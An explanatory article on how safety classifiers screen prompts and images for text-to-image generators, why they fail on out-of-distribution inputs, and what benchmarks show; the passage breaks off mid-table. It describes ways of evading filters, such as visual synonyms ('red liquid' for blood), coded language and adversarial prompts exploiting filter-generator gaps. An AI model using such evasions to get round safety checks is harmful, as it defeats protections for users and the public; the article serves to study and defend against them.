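# Out-of-distribution prompts and image-generation safety: why classifiers miss them and whether broader training data helps

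## How does an image generator screen requests, and when is a prompt out of distribution?

A text-to-image generator draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies that offer one to the public forbid certain pictures, such as extremist propaganda or sexual images of people who did not consent to them. They enforce these rules mostly by machine because there are too many images for people to check them all. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week from that company's tools alone. Much of the screening is done by safety classifiers, which are models that score a prompt or an image for how likely it is to break a content policy.

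To build a safety classifier, people collect prompts or pictures, label each one as allowed or forbidden, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The classifier's training distribution is the range of those examples and how often each kind occurs. Requests that resemble the examples are in-distribution. The classifier is more likely to misjudge requests that don't, which are called out-of-distribution. Training on more varied examples is an obvious remedy, but how much it can help depends on which of the system's several parts fails.

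### The route of one request

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the screening around the image generator that the company added to ChatGPT in October 2023. Newer models have replaced DALL·E 3 but use the same basic screening sequence. For example, a user might ask for a picture of a First World War field hospital, which is a legitimate request but close to what the rules on gore prohibit.

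The request first reaches ChatGPT, which may refuse it because of its safety training. If it doesn't, the text goes through the prompt filter, which here means any check on the text before an image is generated. DALL·E 3 had two. A safety classifier scored the messages between the user and ChatGPT, and blocklists (lists of forbidden words and names) caught particular terms. OpenAI extended the blocklists as early users found new problems. A blocklist catches only the terms entered in it, so a variant that nobody has added gets through.

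ChatGPT also rewrote the prompt. It added detail, which improved the picture, and it helped enforce the policy by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. The generator then drew from the rewritten text, and an image checker, a safety classifier for pictures, could block the result before the user saw it. If the checker flagged a picture for sexual content, the system sent the prompt back to the generator with a special setting that used the checker's score to steer the drawing process away from whatever had triggered the flag. The field hospital prompt should pass all of these checks, unless the picture comes out bloodier than the text.

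When a system rewrites prompts, every later component receives the new text, so the DALL·E 3 generator worked from ChatGPT's prose instead of the user's own words. A filter placed before the rewriting has to handle everything people type, including slang and mistakes, while one placed after it receives text in the fairly uniform style of one language model. Researchers have since tried narrower forms of rewriting, because a rewrite can damage a harmless request. Early versions of DALL·E 3, for example, sometimes added people to a scene that had none. In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), a language model rewrites only the prompts that an earlier step has flagged, and the new version replaces the original only if it passes a second safety check. *SPOT* (2026) is narrower still and replaces only the risky parts of a prompt.

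Once generators could edit photographs, uploads needed screening as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes two checks for child sexual abuse material, both from the child-protection organisation Thorn. One compares each upload with a record of known images, and the other uses a classifier to look for unrecorded ones. Matching against a list, whether of images or words, finds only what is already on the list, while an image or text classifier can also assess new material, though it may be wrong. The system also added a model that reasons about the content policy before it passes or blocks a finished picture.

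In OpenAI's 2026 systems, a reasoning model reads prompts and images together. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes text classifiers that screen prompts first, followed by a single monitor that checks the text, any uploaded picture and the output. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, language models also do the first screening by checking prompts against policy, and the monitor's training covers the intent behind a prompt as well as the policy.

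### How a safety classifier is built

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built the text classifier behind its Moderation API, a screening service that later became part of DALL·E 3's prompt filter. The team first divided undesired text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with subcategories by severity, and wrote instructions for the annotators who would label examples. When instructions were vague, annotators relied on their own judgement and labelled inconsistently, which gave the model conflicting examples to learn from, so the team held regular sessions to settle borderline cases.

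Examples of harmful prompts were also hard to find. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04 percent included self-harm and 0.017 percent included hateful threats. An annotator reading prompts at random would have to read about 250,000 to find a hundred that included self-harm. The team therefore selected likely violations for labelling and had a language model write more. Because engineers construct the training distribution, it may differ considerably from the prompts the classifier later receives. Labelling images is also difficult because an image may not match its prompt. OpenAI at first gave DALL·E 3's training images the same labels as their prompts and had to correct the errors afterwards.

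The next component is an encoder, a model that turns text or pixels into a long list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. Developers rarely train one from scratch. Markov and colleagues took a GPT language model already trained on a large body of text and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each category they wanted to score. For DALL·E 3's check on sexual imagery, OpenAI used CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, kept it frozen (training did not alter it) and added a small scoring model on top. Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download, has a public image checker whose parent model is also CLIP, according to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*.

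The encoder f turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), and a scoring model g turns that list into a score s = g(f(x)) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts g, and sometimes f, until s is high for the examples that annotators marked as violating and low for the others. The system flags x whenever s reaches a threshold t. A classifier with several categories scores each one separately. The inputs and outputs of OpenAI's current public moderation model fit this description. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for every category.

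That procedure doesn't use the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. This can work very well for inputs similar to those examples, but the formula also produces a score for inputs unlike any of them. A low score may therefore mean that the input resembles things annotators passed, or only that it doesn't resemble anything they stopped, and the score alone doesn't show which.

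The choice of threshold affects which mistakes a classifier makes more often. OpenAI's 2025 image system included a classifier to detect whether an uploaded photograph showed a child, and the company tuned it to classify doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it identified 97 percent of the photorealistic children, but about one in five of the images it put in that class did not belong there. OpenAI named younger-looking adults as a typical error.

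### Recall, false positive rate and AUC

In an example with invented counts, 10,000 prompts reach a filter and 100 of them break the policy. Those 100 fall into two groups, depending on whether their wording resembles the filter's training examples.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating, familiar wording | 79 | 1 | 80 |
| Violating, unfamiliar wording | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

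Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of violating prompts that the classifier catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. Because harmless prompts are so much more common than violating ones, even this low rate means that the filter blocks 198 harmless prompts while stopping 90 violating ones. At 4 billion images a week, a 2 percent rate would mean roughly 80 million wrongful refusals.

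Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random violating item higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two violating prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the violating prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, and the AUC is 0.75. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers but is a poor guide to what users will experience, because a live system runs at one particular threshold. OpenAI reported both AUC and results at a particular threshold when comparing classifiers for its DALL·E 3 image checker. Markov and colleagues used a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of flagged items that violate the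 policy. AUPRC depends on how rare violations are in the test set, so it is not interchangeable with AUC.

Each of these numbers depends on both the classifier and the set of test items. The filter in the table has an overall recall of 90 percent, but its recall is 99 percent on familiar wording and 55 percent on unfamiliar wording. If all of next month's violating prompts used unfamiliar wording, recall would fall to 55 percent even if the filter stayed the same.

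### Unfamiliar to which component?

Whether an input is out of distribution depends on which component's training data it is compared with. The generator learned from pictures and their captions, which for DALL·E 3 came from publicly available and licensed sources. The prompt filter learned from labelled text, and the image checker from labelled pictures. These three training distributions do not necessarily cover the same content.

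A prompt can be out of distribution because of its language. Only about 5 percent of the training examples that Markov and colleagues used were in a language other than English, and they had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages, so a request in Finnish could well have been out of distribution for it. If the generator, or the language model that rewrites prompts for it, handles Finnish well, the system will produce an image from a request that the classifier could not reliably judge. If the generator handles Finnish poorly too, the image will probably be a muddle and do little harm. The worrying prompts are therefore those that are out of distribution for the classifier but that the generator handles well. They can become more common as generators improve, even if the classifier doesn't change. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its new generator's photorealism and its ability to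 render text and diagrams created risks that earlier models could not have posed.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. For image generators, it helps to distinguish three kinds.

**A request can describe a known harm in new wording.** The policy covers the content and annotators have labelled many examples of it, but the request is in another language, uses fresh slang or contains a misspelling. This can happen even when the user isn't trying to hide anything. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that their classifier was weak on typos. They also found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's real traffic, probably because users' texts were much longer than the short, often web-scraped passages in those datasets.

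A known harm can also appear in a visual style or come from a source that was missing from the training data. An image checker trained on photographs of wounds may have to assess a woodcut of a wound, or an image from a generator released after the checker was trained. A person would recognise the wound at once, but whether the checker does depends on how close its encoder places the new image to those photographs.

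Safety screening can have gaps where nobody has labelled a harm. Before releasing Images 2.0 in April 2026, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to review generated pictures such as infographics, and the expert judged that a few were accurate enough to help a novice do something dangerous. OpenAI already had a biological-risk policy for text, but it had to write a variant for images and assembled 772 pictures to test its monitor against the new rule. A single product can also have such gaps. Seven of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's public moderation model, including hate and harassment, apply only to text, so if a developer submits a hateful cartoon with no words in it, the model doesn't assess the cartoon under either category.

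More examples can in principle fix the gaps in wording and style, because the rule already exists and annotators can apply it to new material. If no label covers a harm, someone has to notice it and write a rule before anyone can collect examples.

### Innocent prompts, adversarial prompts and "red liquid"

Most out-of-distribution prompts may well be innocent requests from users with an uncommon hobby or language. A random sample of traffic gives a fair idea of how the filter handles these prompts, because they appear in the sample about as often as users write them. Adversarial prompts come from people who want prohibited content and choose their words to avoid the filter. These prompts are selected for the filter's mistakes, and someone whose first attempt fails can try again. Recall measured on ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter catches them.

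OpenAI made a similar distinction in the DALL·E 3 system card. Early versions of the generator occasionally produced suggestive images, most noticeably of women, from plain descriptions of everyday scenes. A prompt filter that allowed these requests was arguably working correctly, since the users had asked for nothing improper. The fault was in the generator, and only a check on the image could have caught it.

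The card distinguished those cases from visual synonyms, which are harmless words or phrases for something that looks like prohibited content. OpenAI's example was "red liquid" in place of "blood". Testers found that early versions of the DALL·E 3 system were vulnerable to this substitution. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness of input classifiers in particular, and that a system needs several layers of protection.

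A visual synonym is an ordinary phrase that produces a picture resembling prohibited content. A text classifier has probably met many similar phrases in prompts about paint or fruit juice, correctly labeled harmless, so a detector for strange-looking prompts would be of little use. The out-of-distribution part is the link between the phrase and a forbidden picture, which the classifier's training lacks because the link depends on how the picture looks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that visual synonyms are far from the prohibited concept as text and converge with it only in the later steps of generating the image, after a prompt filter has finished.

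The prompt's text also can't establish what the user wanted, since a painter and someone seeking a gory image might type the same two words. The image checker has an advantage over the prompt filter here because it examines the generated image, where a pool of blood looks the same whatever the prompt called it. But the checker was also trained on examples, and some images will fall outside its training data, just as some prompts fall outside the filter's.

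## Why do classifiers miss prompts unlike their training data?

Prompt filters and image checkers usually learn by the same procedure. A training program compares the classifier's score for each example with the annotator's label, converts the difference into a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the classifier so that the average loss falls. With f for the encoder and g for the scoring model, the program tries to reduce this quantity:

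average loss = (1/n) × [L(g(f(x₁)), y₁) + … + L(g(f(xₙ)), yₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, y₁ to yₙ are their labels, and L is the loss on a single example. The average loss covers only the training examples, so two classifiers can have the same average loss and still classify a prompt unlike any of those examples in opposite ways. Which classifier training produces depends on the encoder, the design of the network and partly on chance.

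Averaging also gives rare cases little weight. If one type of violation makes up a thousandth of the examples, a classifier can miss every instance of it with little effect on the average.

### A filter that learns one word

Suppose a company trains a prompt filter on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. One word from the company's blocklist appears in 950 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones, so the filter learns to flag only prompts containing that word. The table compares the filter's results on prompts like its training data with its results on a later set, where only one in ten harmful prompts contains the word.

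| | Harmful, with the word | Harmful, without it | Harmless, with the word | Harmless, without it | Recall | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Like the training data | 950 | 50 | 10 | 990 | 95% | 3% |
| Later prompts | 100 | 900 | 10 | 990 | 10% | 45.5% |

The filter is the same in both rows. A real filter would use far more than one word, and training would keep reducing the loss on the 50 harmful prompts that lack that word. The filter could learn what those prompts share with the other 950, or it could memorise each one. Either would lower the average loss, but memorising prompts would not help it recognise harmful prompts that are worded differently.

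Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures, so training on them could not single out the rule the researchers wanted.

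The same paper describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from how common it was there. An image checker could fail in the same way if most of the violating pictures in its training data came from one website or one generator.

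Markov and colleagues found shortcuts in OpenAI's moderation classifier. It rated one short phrase about a group of people as hateful even when the phrase appeared alone, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were labeled harmful. It also gave high hate scores to text with a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. To look for other shortcuts, the team deleted words from training examples until the score dropped below 0.8. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16, so a short fragment was usually enough to produce a high score.

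The team estimated that about 97 percent of these fragments really were unsafe and concluded that the classifier was mostly relying on the right features. That is reassuring about false alarms but much less so about misses, because a check that starts from high-scoring examples can't show whether the classifier would recognize harm when those features are absent. The blocklisted word in the invented example is also a real sign of harm, but the filter misses harmful prompts without the word because it checks for nothing else.

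In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute these misses partly to the training objective. Any function that separates the two classes in the training data satisfies the objective, even one that relies on a shortcut. They studied guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models to screen conversations with chatbots. When they revealed test prompts a tenth at a time, the probability of harm that existing guards assigned often jumped from low to nearly certain at one short fragment.

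The researchers' own guard estimates how probable the whole text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two estimates. On five held-out datasets, they compared this method with asking the same model directly for a label. The new method's F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, was higher on all five, by 0.2 to 8.8 points. However, the gain was under two points on three of the datasets, and the researchers had trained the model for the new method, which may have favored it in the comparison. Changing the objective seems to weaken shortcuts but not eliminate them.

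The same reliance on particular words can block harmless requests. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that some defences refused more harmless inputs after words associated with attacks were added. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) traces this bias to training sets in which particular keywords tend to appear in examples labelled as attacks.

### A limit on the damage

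How much worse can a classifier get when its inputs change? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. One of their examples was a spam filter that learned from one group's email and then has to work for a new user. They call the distribution that supplied the training examples the source, and the one the classifier meets in use the target. Error is the share of items that the classifier gets wrong, whether by missing a violation or by flagging something harmless. The limit is:

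target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Source error is what an ordinary test on in-distribution data measures.

The divergence, d, measures how much the source and target distributions differ, using disagreements between classifiers of the type in question. Any two such classifiers disagree on some fraction of source items and some fraction of target items. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

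The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of this type does well on both distributions.

With a source error of 3 percent, a divergence of 0.2 and a λ of 2 percent, the target error can be at most 3 + 10 + 2 = 15 percent. The limit is much higher for the one-word filter. If the filter and a perfect classifier are both of the type under consideration, λ is zero. The two disagree on 3 percent of the original prompts and 45.5 percent of the later ones, a gap of 42.5 points, so the divergence is at least 0.85. The limit is therefore at least 3 + 42.5 = 45.5 percent, which equals the filter's error rate in the table.

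The formula comes from adding three bounds. On target data, the trained classifier can be wrong only where the best joint classifier is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on target data than on source data. On source data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Broader training data can reduce the divergence by making the source more like the target, but more examples of the same kind of input don't reduce λ. The "red liquid" problem shows why. Suppose an ambiguous phrase occurs in 5 percent of the training prompts, where it is always harmless, and in 5 percent of later prompts, where it always stands for prohibited content. A filter that reads only the text must either flag the phrase or pass it, and either choice is wrong on 5 percent of one set. λ is therefore at least 5 percent, however many prompts the company collects.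 Reducing it further requires other information, such as the surrounding conversation or the finished picture.

Markov and colleagues tried to reduce the divergence between labelled public text and unlabelled text from OpenAI's users by training the encoder to represent both so similarly that a second network could not easily tell them apart. When only the public text was labelled, this raised the AUPRC for self-harm on user traffic from 0.063 to 0.281. After the team added synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled user prompts, the classifier reached 0.621 without this technique, which added only about 0.01. For hate, the technique lowered the AUPRC from 0.843 to 0.818. The team suspected that the model had not found a representation that worked very well for both kinds of text.

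The theory also suggests that a modest number of labelled examples of the kind a classifier will face (target examples) can be more useful than any number of a different kind (source examples). Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Classifiers trained on products whose reviews were less like clothing reviews made more mistakes on clothing reviews. In a calculation with values close to those of the review data, once more than about 3,130 labelled target examples were available, the best choice under the theory was to train on those alone, even if the supply of source examples was unlimited.

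The bound is a ceiling on the error, so a high value doesn't mean that the classifier will do badly. Ben-David and colleagues warned against treating their calculated curves as numerical estimates of the true error, and for two of their product categories the divergence term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Measuring λ requires labelled target data, which a company could use to test its classifier directly. The finite-sample version adds a correction that grows with the flexibility of the classifiers, which makes it hard to get useful numbers for a large neural network.

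The most important point for safety work is that the bound limits the error rate, not recall. If 100 of 10,000 prompts break the policy, a filter that allows every prompt has an error rate of 1 percent and a recall of zero.

### The generator has seen more than the filter

Generators can often draw what a filter doesn't recognise, because they can learn from the enormous number of captioned pictures on the web without labels showing which ones break a policy. A filter needs those labels, which limits its training data. The largest training set in the experiments by Markov and colleagues had about 219,000 labelled texts, and Lek and colleagues trained their guard on 40,000. The generator's training data therefore probably includes styles, subjects and phrasings that are missing from the filter's.

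Some filters let unfamiliar prompts through by design. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a common type that encodes the prompt, compares it with every entry in a fixed set of unsafe prompts, and rejects it if it is close enough to any of them. All other prompts pass, including prohibited requests that are far from every entry.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) calls the mismatch between filter and generator the "filter-generator discrepancy" and reports that adversarial prompts can exploit it. A mismatch could persist even if both were trained on the same data. If they use different encoders, two prompts may be close together in one's representation space but far apart in the other's. Some newer filters avoid this by using the generator's own representations.

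A developer could also remove unsafe pictures from the generator's training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested this by training a generator only on pictures that four separate judges all called safe. The generator still produced unsafe images, perhaps because it could combine harmless elements into a prohibited image. Removing the obvious examples of something therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator can't draw it, so the filter still has to check for it.

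### Why confidence scores give no warning

A classifier's confidence may not drop when it meets a new kind of prompt, so a system that sends only low-confidence cases to a slower check can miss such prompts. In the one-word filter's training data, 1,040 prompts lack the word and 50 of those are harmful, so the filter could reasonably give such a prompt a 5 percent chance of being harmful. Among the later prompts, 1,890 lack the word and 900 of those are harmful, or 48 percent. The filter still gives each of these a 5 percent chance, because its score reflects how often prompts without the word were harmful in training.

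Lowering the threshold wouldn't help either, because every prompt without the word gets the same score. To catch the 900 harmful ones, the company would also have to block 990 harmless ones.

Some neural networks become more confident as inputs get further from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and behaves as a straight-line function within each. The outermost regions extend forever. As an input moves outward through one of them in a two-class classifier, the gap between the two classes' scores normally keeps growing, and the standard formula for turning scores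 into probabilities turns a wide gap into near certainty. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent confidence, a gap of 4 gives 98 percent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent.

Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all of a classifier's scores by a constant. This doesn't solve the problem, because an input far enough from the training data still produces a wide gap between scores, and therefore high confidence. Abstaining when confidence is low fails for the same reason.

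Hein and colleagues noted that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't get arbitrarily far from the training data. It also doesn't cover the attention layers in today's language models. The theorem shows that confidence need not fall with distance from the training data, but finding out how real filters behave requires measuring them.

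Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve public datasets. A well-calibrated classifier is right 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. The researchers grouped verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is called the expected calibration error. If a guard model is 95 percent confident about 100 prompts and right about 75 of them, the gap for that group is 20 points.

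Even WildGuard, which had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, had an average gap of 14.4 points between its confidence and its accuracy. Liu and colleagues plotted the verdicts of four guards on one of the datasets, and three of the guards gave most of their verdicts with at least 90 percent confidence. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8 percent but a calibration error of 34.9 points. A guard can evidently get most of its verdicts right on unusual input even when its confidence is a poor guide to which ones are wrong.

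Newer guards have the same weakness. Lek and colleagues tested guards on seven held-out datasets. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe text above safe text, but it had a calibration error of 13.8 points. Their own guard had the lowest calibration error, at 8.8 points. The top-performing conventional guards also gave more wrong verdicts with over 90 percent confidence than theirs did. No sensible confidence threshold would send those verdicts for review.

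Training a second model to predict when the guard is wrong doesn't fully solve the problem, because the second model faces unfamiliar data too. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), such models did better than assuming the guard was always right. But on 13 held-out datasets, even the best-calibrated combination of guard and predictor was off by about 20 points. All of these tests used text written for chatbots, so the exact figures may not apply to image prompts.

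### Do larger pretrained encoders remove the cause?

A classifier's encoder is usually trained on a huge body of text or images before anyone adds safety labels, so a prompt or image unlike the labelled examples may still resemble the encoder's earlier training data. A good encoder therefore reduces the divergence term in the bound without new labels.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, the encoder behind DALL·E 3's check on sexual imagery, that were trained without one visual style, such as sketches. They handled the missing style better when the rest of their training data covered a wider range of styles. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that CLIP stays robust even after researchers remove training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which suggests that these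 look-alikes don't explain its robustness.

Two works give reasons to be less optimistic about a complete safety classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and then fail under another kind of shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that large-scale pretraining has generally improved robustness, but that language models remain vulnerable to many shifts that occur in real products, including very long texts and multi-turn conversations.

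Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts survive even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because large collections also contain systematic biases. An encoder like CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, not to apply a content policy, so it may represent a medical photograph and a gory one similarly. The scoring model still has to learn the difference by minimising average loss on labelled examples.

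A larger encoder mostly extends the range of prompts a classifier can handle, perhaps by a lot, but some prompts will still fall outside it. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that guard models consistently improved with size but still generalised poorly to settings missing from their training.

Large language models that judge requests directly may depend less on a small set of safety labels, but they can also rely on familiar cues. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested six of them on child safety, partly through requests for entertainment recommendations. Models that did well on prompts that clearly fit a known category of harm did not consistently do well on requests that looked benign. For most of the models, adding a single word associated with harm improved the response. The word may have changed the meaning of some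 requests, so reliance on cues may not explain all of the improvement. But the changes were meant to leave the child's need for protection the same, so a model that recognised that need from the situation should not have required the extra word.

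## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar prompts and images?

An ordinary test tends to understate the loss. Developers usually test a classifier on a random portion of their labelled examples and train it on the rest. Both portions come from the same websites, users and generators, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. A held-out test avoids this by keeping a whole group out of training, such as every example of one concept, visual style, language or image source. Latent Guard, which introduces a prompt filter of the same name, holds out whole concepts.

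### Holding out whole groups

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared two ways of testing classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The first was cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. A classifier built on one language model had an AUC of 0.996 on this test. When Fomin instead tested on each dataset after training only on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. This means the classifier rated a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 9 percent of pairs, up from 0.4 percent. Across classifiers built on four language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

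Part of the reason was that the classifiers could recognise the datasets. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the dataset often revealed the label. But datasets that contained both kinds of prompt also showed a gap.

A classifier may do worse on a held-out group simply because that group is harder. The best check is to test on the same group twice, once with similar examples in the training data and once without. Fomin did roughly this for six datasets that had their own test sets. In all six, accuracy was lower without the training examples, by 1.2 to 25.4 points. These prompts were meant for chatbots and software agents, so the results are good evidence about how to test a filter but only a rough guide to how much accuracy an image-prompt filter would lose.

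The comparison also has to be made at the same false positive rate. Suppose (with invented figures) that an image checker catches 90 percent of violating photographs and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. On woodcuts, it catches 88 percent but wrongly flags 15 percent of harmless ones. If raising the threshold to bring that 15 percent down to 2 reduces recall to 55 percent, the real loss is 35 points rather than 2. A company that can't set a separate threshold for woodcuts should report both rates at its usual threshold, because those are what its users will experience.

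The harmless test items matter for the same reason. If they are all obviously harmless, such as pictures of kittens and sunsets, almost any classifier will have a low false positive rate. *InGuard* (2026) therefore includes harmless prompts that come close to a prohibited category. It also derives its prompts from real images, because prompts written by a language model may reflect patterns in that model's output more than the range of images people want to make.

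### Prompts that look safe

The two large tests of image-prompt filters described here used finished classifiers whose training data the researchers didn't control. The tests therefore measure how well the filters do on difficult prompts, but can't measure how much better they would have done on familiar ones.

In 2023, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues ran a public competition to find prompts that look safe but produce unsafe pictures (*Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Each volunteer typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, picked out any harmful ones and described the harm. Five trained raters judged each submission, and the volunteer earned points for every rater who considered the prompt safe but the picture unsafe. In the first round, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures.

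The team also ran the submissions through five text classifiers and seven image classifiers, and counted an item as flagged if any classifier gave it a high enough score. Despite the aim of the competition, the raters judged 48 percent of the prompts unsafe. The text classifiers caught only 31 percent of those and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the prompts rated safe. The image classifiers caught 86 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the safe ones.

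The text classifiers did worst on coded language, where they caught 9 percent of the prompts that the raters considered unsafe. They caught 34 percent of the unsafe prompts that used visual synonyms, while the image classifiers caught 76 percent of the unsafe pictures those prompts produced. This fits the "red liquid" case, in which the unsafe content is clear from the picture but not from the wording. The image classifiers' accuracy also varied by category. They caught almost every unsafe sexual picture but only 59 percent of the violent ones.

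A better text classifier could have closed only part of this gap. About 44 percent of the unsafe pictures came from prompts that the raters considered safe, so even a filter that agreed with the raters on every prompt would have let those prompts through.

The volunteers chose prompts that had worked, so the recall of 31 percent is a poor guide to recall on ordinary traffic. One volunteer also contributed more than a third of the submissions, and the generators are now several years old.

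*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compared filters more broadly. It used 10,000 harmless prompts from a large record of real use, most of them probably typical of what people ask for, along with 3,750 harmful prompts from several sources and 2,000 adversarial ones. The table shows some of the filters tested, with recall calculated over the harmful and adversarial prompts together.

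| Prompt filter | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word list | 15.6% | 1.6% | 0.570 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 0.923 |
| Azure Text Moderation | 32.4% | 0.2% | 0.776 |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% | 0.933 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 0.851 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 0.680 |
| GPT-4o, given examples | 86.7% | 28.7% | 0.790 |

GPT-4o has the highest recall in the table, but it would have blocked more than half of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation model caught less than half as many violations but has the highest AUC, so its low recall is largely due to its threshold.

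The threshold is only part of the explanation, because recall also varied widely by subject. OpenAI's model caught 70 percent of the sexual prompts, 16 percent of those involving disinformation and 5 percent of those involving copyright. It has no category for disinformation or copyright, so those low figures reflect missing labels rather than a failure to recognise unusual wording. It also caught under 4 percent of the harassment prompts, which is more puzzling because harassment is one of its categories. Perhaps it had learned to recognise text that harasses someone, but not requests for pictures that would.

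The adversarial prompts were sometimes easier to catch than other harmful prompts. OpenAI's model caught about 70 percent of them but only about 30 percent of the others. The most likely explanation is that the adversarial prompts were mostly about subjects the model covers well. An average over a mixed test set can therefore hide both the worst failures and their cause.

A separate test combined a prompt filter with an image checker. Up to 58.5 percent of the prompts from some attack methods passed both, but people confirmed a harmful image for at most 8.25 percent.

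### Web images and generated images

Researchers can measure the effect of an unfamiliar source more directly with pictures by running the same checker on web images and on generated images of similar subjects. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight checkers this way. The researchers searched for 158 unsafe keywords in LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and in Lexica, a gallery of images generated mostly with Stable Diffusion. Three of them labelled the results. After removing pictures that nobody could classify, they had 10,146 images, split almost equally between the two sources, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

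The labels cover 11 categories from an early content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Five of the checkers were conventional classifiers. Four of these (Q16, MultiHeaded, NSFW_Detector and the filter built into Stable Diffusion) used CLIP as their encoder, and the fifth, NudeNet, learned from labelled images without a pretrained encoder. The other three checkers were built on the vision-language models LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, which give written answers to written questions about an image. The researchers asked each model whether each image was safe, and in most cases included the relevant part of the policy in the question.

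Qu and colleagues reported F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The comparison is widest for sexual content, which seven of the eight checkers cover.

| Checker | Safety training images | F1, web images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---:|---:|
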